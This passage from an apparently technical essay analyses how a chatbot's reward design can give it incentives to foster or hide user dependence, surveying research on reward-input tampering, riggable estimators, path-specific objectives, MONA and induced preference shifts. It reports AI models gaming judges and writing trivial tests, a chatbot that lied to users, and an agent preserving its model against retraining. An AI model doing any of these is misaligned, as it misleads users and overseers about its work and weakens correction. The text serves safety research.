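An operator might prefer to give the chatbot a penalty of 1 for each user whose estimated probability of dependence is above 0.5, and none for the rest. If the estimate starts at 0.30, the chatbot gets no penalty when it doesn't ask. If it asks, 38% of users say "yes" and their estimates rise above 0.5, so the average penalty is 0.38 and the chatbot does better by not asking.

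Coaching doesn't change this. After a "yes", it would bring the probability back down to 0.32 and avoid the penalty. But coaching has its own penalty of 0.2 each time, or 0.08 per user on average, while not asking still has none.

When the starting belief is 0.60, the chatbot instead prefers to ask. Its average charge is 1 if it doesn't ask and 0.56 if it does, because a "no" lowers the belief to 0.27. A different question can reduce the charge further. Suppose a third of dependent users would say "yes" to "Do you panic when I am offline?" and nobody else would. A "yes" then makes dependence certain, and a "no" lowers the belief to exactly 0.5, which is not above the threshold. The average charge falls to 0.20, although 60% of users are still dependent. If the question revealed every user's state perfectly, the average charge would be 0.60.

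The emotional-support chatbot that lied to some of its users exploited a threshold from the other side. Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example has the same structure. A prosecutor wants convictions, 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. By choosing the best investigation, the prosecutor can get 60% of defendants convicted, even though the judge knows how the prosecutor designed it and the prosecutor has to report the result honestly. The weekly chatbot resembles a defence lawyer who gets to choose the investigation.

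The shape of the charge determines whether the agent gains from information. The table shows the average charge from a starting belief of 0.30:

| Charge | Without asking | After asking |
|---|---|---|
| The belief itself | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The square of the belief | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| The square root of the belief | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 1 if the belief is above 0.5 | 0 | 0.38 |

Squaring the estimate penalises near-certain dependence more heavily, which a designer might want, but it also penalises the chatbot for learning anything. *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs* (2016) points out that a reward defined on the hidden state is always linear in the belief. An operator can therefore avoid the problem by giving each state a penalty and applying the average penalty under the belief. The operator can still use a threshold to decide when a person should review a case, as long as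 the review doesn't affect the chatbot's reward.

Designers sometimes want a reward that depends on the agent's belief. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) describes models that add a term ρ(b) to the ordinary reward, often to reward the agent for reducing its uncertainty. Such a bonus would give the chatbot a reason to ask its question. It could also reward the chatbot for making users easier to classify, since the chatbot is less uncertain about a user who is clearly dependent than about one who might be.

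### An estimator that takes answers at face value

So far, the belief has been correct. Now suppose a separate estimator works out the charge and always assumes that dependent users say "yes" 80% of the time. The chatbot often remarks that everybody checks their decisions with someone, and dependent users come to say "yes" only 30% of the time, though they are as dependent as before.

| | Before the remarks | After, with the same estimator | After, with a correct update |
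|---|---|---|---|
| Users who say "yes" | 38% | 23% | 23% |
| Estimate after "yes" | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Estimate after "no" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Average estimate | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Users who are dependent | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The chatbot saves 0.08 per user. Ordinary estimation error can be just as large, but the agent gains from changing its behaviour only if that behaviour affects the error.

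Repeating the question makes the estimate worse. Before the remarks, a dependent user asked ten times would have said "yes" about eight times, and the estimator would have given a 99.9% probability of dependence. After the remarks, the user says "yes" about three times, and the same estimator gives 0.2%. A correct update on those ten answers gives 36%.

The right-hand column of the table illustrates a result proved in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2024), about a person whose AI assistant can interfere with what they see. If the person knows the assistant's policy, interference can make their beliefs less certain but not miscalibrated. Someone who takes a thermometer reading at face value can end up with miscalibrated beliefs. For a chatbot still in training, the estimator would also need to know how training changes the policy.

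Correct updating stops the chatbot from gaining by distorting the estimate if its penalty is proportional to the belief, but not if the penalty applies only above a threshold. After the remarks, no single answer can raise a correct belief above 0.39. A chatbot penalised only above 0.5 would therefore receive no penalty, even though the estimator made no mistake.

The POMDP formula can already represent such effects, because the observation probabilities O(o | s′, a) depend on the agent's action a. The fixed estimator is wrong because it uses the same probabilities whatever the chatbot has said. If the chatbot plans with those probabilities, it will not expect to gain from the remarks, since its model implies that they cannot change the belief on average. A chatbot that learns by trial and error from the penalties it actually receives can discover the gain without modelling why the remarks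 work.

### Tampering with the input to the reward

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues treat this as a problem separate from changing the reward function. The reward function stays as the designer wrote it, but the information that feeds it no longer matches the world. They write the observation as

Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where Sₜ is the state and Θₜ describes how the features that matter for the task show up in what the reward function receives. In the example, Θ consists of the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Reward-input tampering happens when the agent pushes Θ outside the range its designers intended. The route to watch for in a causal influence diagram is

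action → Θ → observation → reward

which bypasses the state.

Their illustration is another version of the game with rocks and diamonds. The agent sees only four squares at a time and earns reward for the diamonds it sees in the goal area. Stepping on a particular square adds a fake diamond to its view, as if it had taped a small picture to its camera lens. It earns the most by covering the view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

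Everitt and colleagues allow for harmless changes in what a camera shows. An agent that turns its head changes its view without tampering. A chatbot that spends a week on tenancy law because the user's lease is due does something similar, even if the estimator learns less about the user that week. Teaching users to sound independent is closer to tampering, like taping a picture to the lens. Many cases fall in between, such as a chatbot that gradually stops raising subjects on which users would show dependence, so the operator has to specify which kinds of influence are acceptable.

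The incentive also depends on whether the agent and the reward function use the same observations. If they do, the agent loses useful information when it corrupts them, which gives it some reason to leave them alone. Everitt and colleagues note that this reason disappears if the two have different observations. An estimator that uses only a weekly questionnaire has this problem, because the chatbot could make the questionnaire useless and still learn all it needs from the conversation.

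### Rewards based on the agent's belief

One remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to base the reward on the agent's belief about the state. The expected cost Σₛ b(s) c(s) is a penalty of this kind if b is the belief the agent plans with. An agent that has taped fake diamonds to its own lens can still keep track of where the real ones are, so the tampering need not change its belief or its reward.

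Everitt and colleagues add the condition that the reward function must decode the belief correctly. This is easy if the belief is a pair of labelled probabilities, such as 0.63 and 0.37. But the belief can also be the internal state of a neural network, which has no labels. If the reward function decodes some of these states incorrectly, the agent can gain by entering them.

The belief also has to contain the relevant fact. Representing real diamonds helps a model trained to predict observations, because the fake ones can come off and reveal the real ones. But if dependent users and users having a hard month write the same messages, a model trained to predict a user's next message gains little from representing dependence.

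Another difficulty is that the predictive model that produces the agent's beliefs may change. Everitt and colleagues give the example of two models that both assign 90% probability to the state being 1, but one represents this as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first would encourage the opposite behaviour if the operator switched to the second.

How an agent responds to such changes depends on whether it plans around them:

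- **An agent that takes future changes into account** may have an instrumental goal to preserve its current predictive model (Claim 8 in the paper). Otherwise, its later decisions will serve what it currently regards as the wrong objective.
- **An agent that ignores future changes** has no instrumental goal to influence the model (Claim 9). It chooses each action as if its current model would guide all its later decisions.

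Both results assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

Suppose the operator of the weekly chatbot suspects that its model underestimates dependence and plans to retrain it on conversations that reveal the error. A chatbot that plans around the retraining could gain by avoiding such conversations. A chatbot that leaves the retraining out of its plans would neither resist nor encourage it, but those plans would rest on a false assumption about its own future. Neither chatbot gains by corrupting its model, but the first could gain by preserving a model that is already wrong, which would keep its penalty for dependence too low.

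The people who correct the model are a further weak point. Everitt and colleagues assume that the intended task stays fixed, but users' views of their own dependence can change, and the chatbot can influence them. If the operator retrains the estimator on users' answers to "Do you rely on this chatbot too much?", the path rule reveals a new route:

reply → user's opinion of their dependence → answer → retrained estimator → later charge

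A chatbot that plans around the estimator's retraining might persuade users that they are fine, so that their answers don't make the estimator stricter. A chatbot that ignores the retraining has no reason to do this. But if the penalty depends directly on users' current opinions, either chatbot can gain by changing those opinions, whether or not the estimator is retrained.

### Estimates that the agent can rig

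*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies a similar problem in agents that must learn their reward function while acting on it. Its running example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Being a banker is worth 10 to a child who should be a banker, and being a doctor is worth 1 to a child who should be a doctor. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask.

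They call a learning process riggable if its expected result depends on the agent's policy. In an unriggable process, the expected result is the same whatever the agent does. Statisticians call this property a martingale, and it kept the average belief at 0.30 in the proportional case. A process is "uninfluenceable", which is a stricter condition, if facts about the world determine the answer and the agent can only discover them. An estimate of dependence is riggable if the agent can shift its average while users' true state stays the same. The fixed estimator is riggable, since the remarks moved its average from 0.30 to 0.22.

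In one of their experiments, the agent avoided a question whose answer it could already predict. It moved around a small grid with money in one place and a stethoscope in another. Both parents would have said "doctor", but until the agent asked, it gave each of the two reward functions half weight. The agent learned to go straight to the money without asking the parents, which gave it an apparent reward of 4.9. Under the reward function the parents would have named, it earned −0.1, while fetching the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

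A chatbot could do the same with its question about dependence. Suppose the estimator leaves a user at 0.30 until they answer, and the chatbot can tell from the conversations who is dependent. It asks only the others. Their average estimate falls to 0.20, the dependent users stay at 0.30, and the overall average is 0.23. The error arises because the estimator treats the absence of a question as uninformative, when here it identifies the dependent users perfectly. Every answer is honest and uninfluenced by the chatbot, and the estimator uses the right probabilities for each one.

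An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another example from the paper, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The probability of being rewarded for a white win stays at one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will swap them because losing at chess is easier than winning.

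For the same reason, a stable average doesn't show that an estimate of dependence is sound. If dependent users say "yes" 30% of the time and other users come to say it 41% of the time, the fixed estimator's average is still 0.30. But the estimator now rates the dependent users at 0.26 on average and the others at 0.32, so an operator who sets a limit for each user would protect the wrong people.

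Armstrong and colleagues use an envelope to show when an agent can influence its own reward. An agent told to maximise the reward someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't change that reward, but if it is told to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write the reward itself. A chatbot likewise can't affect a questionnaire that users complete before they first use it, but their answers don't show how they have changed since. Armstrong and colleagues propose using the reward that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. For dependence, the equivalent is the answer a user would have given without the chatbot's remarks. Nobody can observe that answer, so the operator would have to predict it.

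### How distortion would show in practice

Before release, a designer can adapt the two-run test for user tampering. In the first run, the chatbot trains with simulated users whose answers it can influence. In the second, the designer fixes how users in each state answer and when they receive the question, but the chatbot can still make them more or less dependent. If the chatbot acts differently in the two runs, some of its behaviour in the first depended on changing the evidence. Like the original test, this one can find only effects the designer built into the simulation.

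After release, the operator needs an outside measure of dependence that the chatbot's training never uses. The warning sign is a fall in the chatbot's estimate without a fall in the outside measure. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes the equivalent problem in training language models on human feedback. The usual training charts show the reward rising as intended even after quality has begun to fall. Only a separate evaluation reveals the decline, and developers often omit that evaluation or run it only at the end.

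Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) recorded this pattern in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to answer medical questions. A weaker AI judge scored each answer against a list of criteria, and that score was the reward. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge not used in training graded the same test answers. Both scores rose at first. After about 240 steps, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising, reaching 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from about 68% to 46%.

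The stronger judge may also be wrong, so the size of the gap between the two scores means little. Yang and colleagues looked at the direction of the curves instead. A judge that is too strict or too generous by a constant amount shifts its whole curve up or down, but can't make it fall while the other rises. A judge whose errors change as the model changes could still produce that pattern, so they also checked which criteria the training judge wrongly marked as met, and found signs that the model had learned to write to a template.

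*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) suggests reporting both scores and how far the gap between them has moved from its starting value. Suppose the estimator starts at 0.30 and an outside questionnaire at 0.35, and a year later the estimator has fallen to 0.22 while the questionnaire is still at 0.35. The gap has grown from 0.05 to 0.13, so 0.08 of it is new. This comparison requires both measures to use the same scale. The paper also warns that an exploit may be present from the start, in which case the gap may not grow.

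In their study of ChatGPT, Phang and colleagues received 4,076 survey responses, but could compare answers with automated labels of the conversations for only about 400 users, partly because they restricted that analysis to people who wrote mostly in English. If an operator made a similar comparison using a yes-or-no measure and two independent samples of 400, random variation would often move the result by 0.03 and occasionally by 0.06. The operator could probably detect a drift of 0.08, but not one of 0.03. The operator would need several times as many people to find out whether the chatbot makes some groups look better and others worse.

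Questionnaires also have faults. Milton and colleagues found that young adults who called themselves dependent agreed more than others with statements that chatbots are exciting and beneficial. Scores on a scale with such items could fall because users had become bored with the technology, or because the chatbot had changed how they saw themselves, which would affect both the questionnaire and the agent's estimate. How users manage during an outage is harder to distort because it depends on what they can do, not on how they describe it.

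The outside measure has to stay out of the training reward. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that checking a model with a detector is fundamentally different from training the model against it.

It is unclear how readily today's models would distort an estimate of a user's state. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) built four text datasets to test whether overseers could catch an AI that manipulates several measurements to appear successful, and found much room for improvement. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two studies of reward hacking in language models and rated the evidence as weak but positive. In one of them, from 2024, models first trained on simpler exploits tampered with their reward in new settings less than 1% of the time, but further training did not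 eliminate the behaviour. The review notes that such conditions may not arise naturally.

Yang and colleagues' result came from ordinary training, but their judge read text that the model had written. An estimator of dependence mostly reads what users write, so a chatbot would have to change how people describe themselves, which is probably slower and less reliable. The chatbot could also distort the estimate by choosing whom to ask, which doesn't require influencing anyone. An operator who lets the chatbot decide when to ask the question should check for that first.

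## Choosing a design that limits the incentive

An operator who finds that a chatbot gains by making its users dependent can change the objective so that dependence no longer brings any reward, or can penalize dependence enough to outweigh the gain. These remedies conflict because a penalty gives the chatbot an incentive to control dependence, and perhaps to distort the estimate of dependence used to set the penalty. Removing the reward avoids both incentives, but it also leaves the chatbot with no incentive to avoid making people dependent by accident.

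### Scoring a reply as if the user had not changed

Farquhar and colleagues proposed path-specific objectives to remove the incentive. They designed these objectives for what they call delicate state, a part of the world that is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. Their example is a person's political beliefs. Designers may have no defensible way to rank these beliefs, but an agent that sets out to change them can do a lot of damage.

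Dependence fits this description well because the point at which it becomes harmful varies by person and by ability. Trust is easy to manipulate, but it fits less well because designers can at least state a target for it, which is to match the agent's reliability.

An ordinary agent scores an action by all the reward that follows, including any that comes from changing the user. A path-specific objective leaves that part out:

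score(a) = E[U(a, Z_d)]

U is the total reward, and Z_d is the course the delicate state would have followed if the agent had taken a default action d. Everything else responds to the agent's real action a. That action no longer affects U through the delicate state, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive over that state.

In the earlier example about use, a week of coaching earned the chatbot 1.0 and a week of reassurance 0.8. Reassurance also had a 10% chance of making the user dependent, and a dependent user brought in 2.0 in every later week. If coaching is the default, the two objectives compare as follows:

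| Objective | Weeks counted | Coach throughout | Reassure once, then coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Path-specific | 3 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Ordinary | 10 | 10.0 | 10.7 |
| Path-specific | 10 | 10.0 | 9.8 |

With the path-specific objective, the chatbot loses 0.2 by reassuring and never gets it back, because every later week counts as if the user had been coached. In this example, coaching scores higher with either default, because making reassurance the default would raise both three-week totals by 0.2.

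Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the default course. The designer can simulate the user under a trusted policy, apply a rule about how the state usually changes, or freeze the state at its current value. Freezing is the crudest, but it spares the designer from estimating how often reassurance makes people dependent. With any method, the default must not depend on the agent's action, or the incentive returns.

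In a small test world, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path, while the path-specific agent takes the long one. When the researchers made a tenth of the path-specific agent's moves random, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then chose the short path.

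Farquhar and colleagues think this is often what designers want, because the agent still adapts to changes it did not seek. This is less reassuring in a chatbot, because a path-specific chatbot would still take advantage of users who were already dependent, even though it would not try to make anyone dependent. It could also single out vulnerable users, as Williams and colleagues' chatbots did, because doing so does not require changing anyone.

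The objective is also hard to calculate. Suppose this week's reply affects what the user writes next week, and that message affects both next week's reward and the user's later dependence. The operator needs the message the user would write after the real reply to calculate the reward, and the one the same user would write after the default reply to calculate dependence. No experiment can produce both messages, so the objective is generally not identifiable from experiments beyond one step. The operator can simulate them, but the result then depends on the designer's model of the user.

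### Whether the side effects are harmless

An agent with no incentive to change a user may still change them by accident. Path-specific objectives are safe only if such changes are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues call a state stable if it meets this condition. They compare a stable delicate state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. Stability is hard to prove, though one bad example can disprove it.

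Their second experiment used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, in which people become more interested in whatever they see. The researchers treated users' interests as delicate but allowed the recommender to build loyalty. Path-specific scoring slowed the drift in interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Interests still drifted, as they did somewhat even with random recommendations. In this simulation, accurate recommendations sped up the drift because they showed people the same topics more often.

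*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a recommender whose algorithm assumes that preferences are fixed, so it cannot plan to change them. In the paper's mathematical model, users' preferences drift towards what they see. The recommender can still polarise users, especially if it rarely tries anything other than its current best guess.

Dependence looks unstable in the same way. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, people did worse on their own after about 15 minutes with an assistant, although nobody had trained it to make them dependent. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) gives a theoretical model of how this could continue, in which people delegate more when doing so improves their immediate results, and their skill changes with use and disuse. In this model, AI can improve a person's performance at first but leave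 it worse in the long run than if they had never used AI. Small differences in initial skill or reliance can decide which outcome a person reaches. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) studied an assistant that offers help unprompted, and found hints in participants' accounts that some put off judgements or actions in the hope that the assistant would step in.

Ordinary helpfulness therefore seems to be enough to cause dependence, and a path-specific objective would not prevent it.

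Trust is probably more stable, provided that users see how the advice turns out, because their experience then moves their trust toward the agent's reliability. Jones and colleagues found that without such feedback, trust tends to start high and stay there. A path-specific agent would have no incentive to correct it. The objective would also rule out some useful influence. Chen and colleagues' robot earned people's trust by moving the bottles before the wine glass, but it would have had no incentive to do so if it had scored its actions as though trust could not change.

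### When the charge cancels out

Adding a penalty for dependence to a path-specific objective does not fix this if the objective leaves out every path through dependence. The chatbot then scores each reply as if dependence had followed its default course, so every reply gets the same penalty and the penalty doesn't affect which one it chooses.

In the ten-week budget example, reassurance earned 1.0 a week and coaching earned 0.7. With a penalty of 1.0 per dependent week, an ordinary objective gives always coaching a score of 5.7 and always reassuring 5.5, so the chatbot coaches everyone and 10% of users are dependent at the end. Under the path-specific objective, the penalty is the same for both policies, so it doesn't affect which one scores higher. The chatbot then reassures everyone, and 57% of users end up dependent.

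The penalty works only because the chatbot can change its size by changing the user. A designer cannot completely remove the incentive to change the user while still basing the penalty on the user's actual state.

But the designer can choose which paths to remove, since Farquhar and colleagues define the objective for any selection of paths. The designer could remove the most harmful path, in which dependence leads to more use and so to more reward, and keep the path from dependence to the penalty. Suppose reassurance gives a reward of 1.0 and coaching 0.8, and a dependent user again yields 2.0 a week. Over ten weeks, if the agent coaches in every week after the first, an ordinary objective needs a penalty above 1.42 per dependent week to make coaching the better choice in week one. Removing the path through use lowers that threshold to 0.22.

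A smaller penalty also means the chatbot gains less by distorting the estimate. It would still gain something by making users look independent, so the operator would have to check for that. The same split could work for trust, by penalising the gap between trust and reliability while ignoring any extra use that trust brings. Farquhar and colleagues did not test such a split, and it would still depend on a model of the user.

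### Keeping users near a safe course

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, penalise influence whether or not the system has an incentive to exert it. Their method starts from "safe shifts", changes in users' preferences that the designer has some reason to trust, and penalises a recommender for moving users away from them.

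The first step is to learn how users change. The researchers trained a neural network on records of what a recommender showed people and what they chose. The network estimates each person's next preferences, and a fixed rule turns these into predicted choices. The designer can feed the predicted choices back into the network to simulate how people would change under a recommender that nobody has used yet.

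The second step is to compare those changes with a baseline. One baseline is the user's initial preferences. The other is how preferences would change if the recommendations were random, which the researchers call natural preference shifts. The penalised recommender then maximises the sum of

xₜ · uₜ + xₜ · u₀ + xₜ · nₜ

where xₜ is the item the user chose, uₜ their current preferences, u₀ their initial preferences and nₜ their naturally shifted ones. Each product is high when the item suits those preferences. The recommender therefore does best with items that would also have appealed to the people its users were, and to the people they would have become without it.

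The researchers tested this on simulated users who were more predictable, and so more profitable, with some preferences than with others. A recommender that planned ahead pushed the users towards one of the preferences that made them more predictable.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
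| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalty kept users much closer to both baselines. It reduced engagement by 30% in the far-sighted recommender, although the paper calls the loss of engagement slight. Without a penalty, the short-sighted recommender also shifted its users, though less, so a short horizon did not prevent the problem.

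These results come from training on the simulated users themselves. An operator would have to rely on the learned model. For recommenders trained inside that model, it overestimated the score of the unpenalised one, at 7.17 against a true score of 3.36, but was nearly right about the penalised one, at 15.15 against 15.52. It still ranked them correctly. One likely reason for the overestimate is that the unpenalised recommender pushed users into states that were rare in the historical records. If so, the model would be least reliable for the agents that most need checking.

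This method would suit trust better than dependence because it needs a known rule linking the hidden state to behaviour. Chen and colleagues' model of when people step in provides such a rule for trust, but no comparable rule separates dependent users from those having a hard month.

It is also unclear what the natural course of dependence would be. A chatbot that gives random replies would not show how people normally live. If the baseline were having no chatbot, nobody would depend on one, so even harmless dependence would count as a departure from that baseline. Coaching seems a more sensible baseline, much as *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing an educational system with a human tutor.

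*Constructive Alignment* also acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention is not enough when a person's existing course is already harmful, as in addiction. Suppose a user is dependent and, if left alone, would recover with probability 0.05 each week. The chance that they are still dependent after ten weeks is 60%, compared with 17% under the coaching policy from the budget example. A penalty on distance from the baseline would penalise this 43-point fall as much as a 43-point rise. For dependence, the designer should therefore penalise only changes in the harmful direction. This requires judging which direction is harmful, and safe shifts were meant partly to avoid that kind of judgement.

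### Which version of the user should judge

Using the user's own judgement as the standard, instead of a baseline, is also difficult because the agent can change that judgement. Carroll and colleagues (2024) model this as a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, which adds a cognitive state θ to the ordinary MDP. θ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, such as their preferences or moods. The reward R_θ(s, a, s′) depends on θ, and the agent's actions can change θ. The designer therefore has to decide which θ to use to evaluate each step before anyone can say which policy is best.

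Their main example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy content but, if the system shows it to him, becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. He rates the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. If the system adds up the ratings he gives at the time, the total is zero after two exposures and positive from the third, so over any longer period its best policy is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable, so the mathematics alone cannot determine whether the system should serve Bob's original preferences or his later ones.

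They compared eight possible objectives:

| Objective | Who judges each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at that moment | Rewards changing users so that they are easier to please |
| Final reward | The user at the end | Ignores objections the user had earlier |
| Initial reward | The user at the start | Can lock the user into old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The user as they would have become without the system | Gives up on improving that course, and can still reward influence |
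| Constrained real-time reward | The user at that moment, but the system must not alter how they change | Often allows little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The user at that moment, one step at a time | Still rewards influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | The version of the user that the designer considers right | Someone has to choose that version |
| ParetoUD | All versions, none of whom may be worse off than if the system did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

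All eight either allow unwanted influence or are too cautious to be much use. *Constructive Alignment* criticises ParetoUD for being too cautious. Doing nothing always passes ParetoUD's test, so in practice ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing.

Suppose the weekly user asks the chatbot in January to make them try every decision themselves before it gives a verdict. By March, after several verdicts, they want to be told what to do. Initial reward favours coaching, and real-time reward favours a verdict. Final reward also favours a verdict if the user still wants one at the end, even if they want it because of the chatbot's earlier verdicts. ParetoUD may allow neither, since the January user objects to verdicts and the March user objects to coaching.

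Initial reward gives the most attractive answer here, but only because this user started out wanting to decide alone. If a user wanted verdicts from the first day, the chatbot would keep giving them. If Bob began as a conspiracy theorist and stopped being one by chance, the best policy under initial reward would be to convert him back. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* similarly argues that systems tied to users' historical preferences become steadily more misaligned as circumstances change.

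Using a person's initial preferences doesn't always remove the reason to influence them either. Carroll and colleagues borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into a life he then dislikes and keep encouraging him to continue.

Trust avoids much of this problem because the designer can judge it against the agent's record, without deciding which version of the user to believe. If the chatbot is right 70% of the time, a user who treats it as infallible is mistaken, whatever their preferences.

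People manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes count. Carroll and colleagues think AI systems may be able to reach similarly acceptable compromises, so they do not rule out good design.

### Planning less far ahead

Shortening the agent's horizon removes its reason to invest in a user's dependence, but it also stops the agent from avoiding harm that appears later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the benefit without the drawback. The agent still optimises one step at a time, but its reward has two parts:

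reward = immediate result + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be. The overseer gives it without waiting to see what happens. The agent therefore has an incentive to influence the immediate result and the overseer's opinion, but not any later state or reward.

In one experiment, a language model from 2024 had to write tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program would pass. The version trained with MONA scored lower on the measured reward but did much better on separate, high-quality tests.

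For the weekly chatbot, the overseer could penalize each reply in advance for the dependence it is likely to cause. Suppose reassurance scores 1.0 this week and coaching scores 0.8. The overseer expects reassurance to make the user dependent with probability 0.10, for 20 weeks on average, and sets a penalty of 0.2 per dependent week. The expected penalty is 0.4, which lowers the score for reassurance to 0.6, so the chatbot coaches. If the overseer thought the probability was only 0.02, reassurance would score 0.92 and the chatbot would reassure.

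This partly resolves the conflict between penalising dependence and removing the incentive to control it. The chatbot is penalised for accidental harm, but it cannot reduce the penalty by coaxing the user to sound independent afterwards, because the penalty does not depend on what the user says next. An overseer could reward honest statements about the chatbot's limits in the same way, to keep the user's trust in line with the chatbot's reliability.

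The design then depends on the overseer's forecasts. The best evidence for these forecasts would come from randomised trials like Kirk and colleagues', which show how different styles affect people on average. The overseer would also have to see the user's history, since the twenty-fifth verdict may do more harm than the first. Ratings of how satisfying a reply feels would probably not be enough, as Sharma and colleagues warn. The overseer also cannot wait to see how each user turns out, because when Farquhar, Varma and colleagues let approval depend on outcomes, the agent could again learn harmful multi-step strategies.

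Farquhar, Varma and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not help with harm done in a single step. A chatbot that flatters users because the overseer likes flattery would keep flattering them. In early 2025, they advised against using the method on the systems of that time, because it can reduce performance and the risks were still limited.

Another option is to shorten the relationship. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser that can only talk. The user follows its advice with probability ε, a measure of reliance that the adviser's messages can raise. In each round, the adviser can give its most helpful answer or a slightly less useful one that builds reliance. In Oberman's numerical example, the reliance-building answer lowers approval by 0.1 now. Starting from no reliance, it adds 0.01 to approval in every later round, and γ is 0.95.

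If every session lasts 15 rounds and reliance then returns to zero, the first such message adds only 0.097 to the adviser's reward over the remaining 14 rounds, which is too little to make building reliance worthwhile, so the adviser never does it. With 16 rounds, the message adds 0.102, which is enough. If reliance never resets or fades, the adviser's best policy is to build it for the first 64 rounds, until the user follows the advice about 47% of the time.

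Oberman also considers a fixed cap on ε, which limits how much control the user can lose from then on. Unless the cap is very tight, though, the adviser still gains by building reliance up to it. A short enough reset removes the reason to build reliance, but it does not limit how far reliance can rise within a session. Neither measure restores control the user has already lost or addresses the loss of skill through disuse, which can happen even when the adviser has no incentive to build reliance.

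The reset assumes that wiping a chatbot's memory after 15 conversations also resets the user's trust and dependence, which is doubtful because the user would still remember the chatbot. In Allcott and colleagues' study of phone habits, the habit stock took about 12 days to halve even with no use. For the reset to work as it does in the model, users would need a real break from the chatbot, which would be hardest on dependent users. Trust would also survive the reset unless the user had a reason to revise it.

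### A separate estimator that users can check

Many of these designs still need an estimate of the user's state, if only to check whether they work. An operator can keep the estimator separate from the chatbot and hold it fixed while the chatbot trains. The operator can then check the estimator against outside measures and replace it between chatbot versions if it is out of date.

Such measures have to cover more than one reply. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls for new measures that capture reliance across turns of conversation. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026) explains that comparing pairs of replies lets raters judge the replies but not dependence or autonomy, which have to be observed across many decisions and sessions.

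*Beyond Feeling Better* also proposes recording three facts about each decision that involves the user's values: whether they freely sought or endorsed the guidance, whether their own goals directed it, and whether they evaluated it before acting. It argues that reliance can preserve the user's autonomy when all three hold. Unlike a count of verdicts, these records could distinguish a user who weighs each verdict from one who simply obeys. They would be safer as an outside check than as a reward, because a chatbot rewarded for them could learn to end every verdict with "Does that fit your goals?" just to get a yes.

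The estimator's accuracy matters as much as its independence. The vulnerability predictor in Manir and Oates's chatbot reached a correlation of 0.67 with the labelled values, which leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. An estimator working only from conversation, without a written description of the user, would probably do worse. Trust is easier to check from outside, because an operator can give users cases with known answers and count how often they accept right and wrong advice.

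Users could help correct the estimate if they could see it. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes an interface that shows people what a chatbot has inferred about them, such as their gender, with a confidence percentage. Every attribute starts as "unknown". Users can pin an attribute to a different value, and the chatbot rewrites its answer to match.

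A similar display for dependence could address a problem that more messages cannot solve. A user whose parent is in hospital could see that the chatbot has classified them as probably dependent, and explain that they are having a hard month. But a dependent user might sincerely deny it, and being told they are dependent could change how they see themselves. If corrections reduced the charge, the chatbot would also have an incentive to encourage users to make them. The operator could let corrections affect how the chatbot treats the user, but exclude them when calculating the charge.

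### When the safeguard becomes a tool

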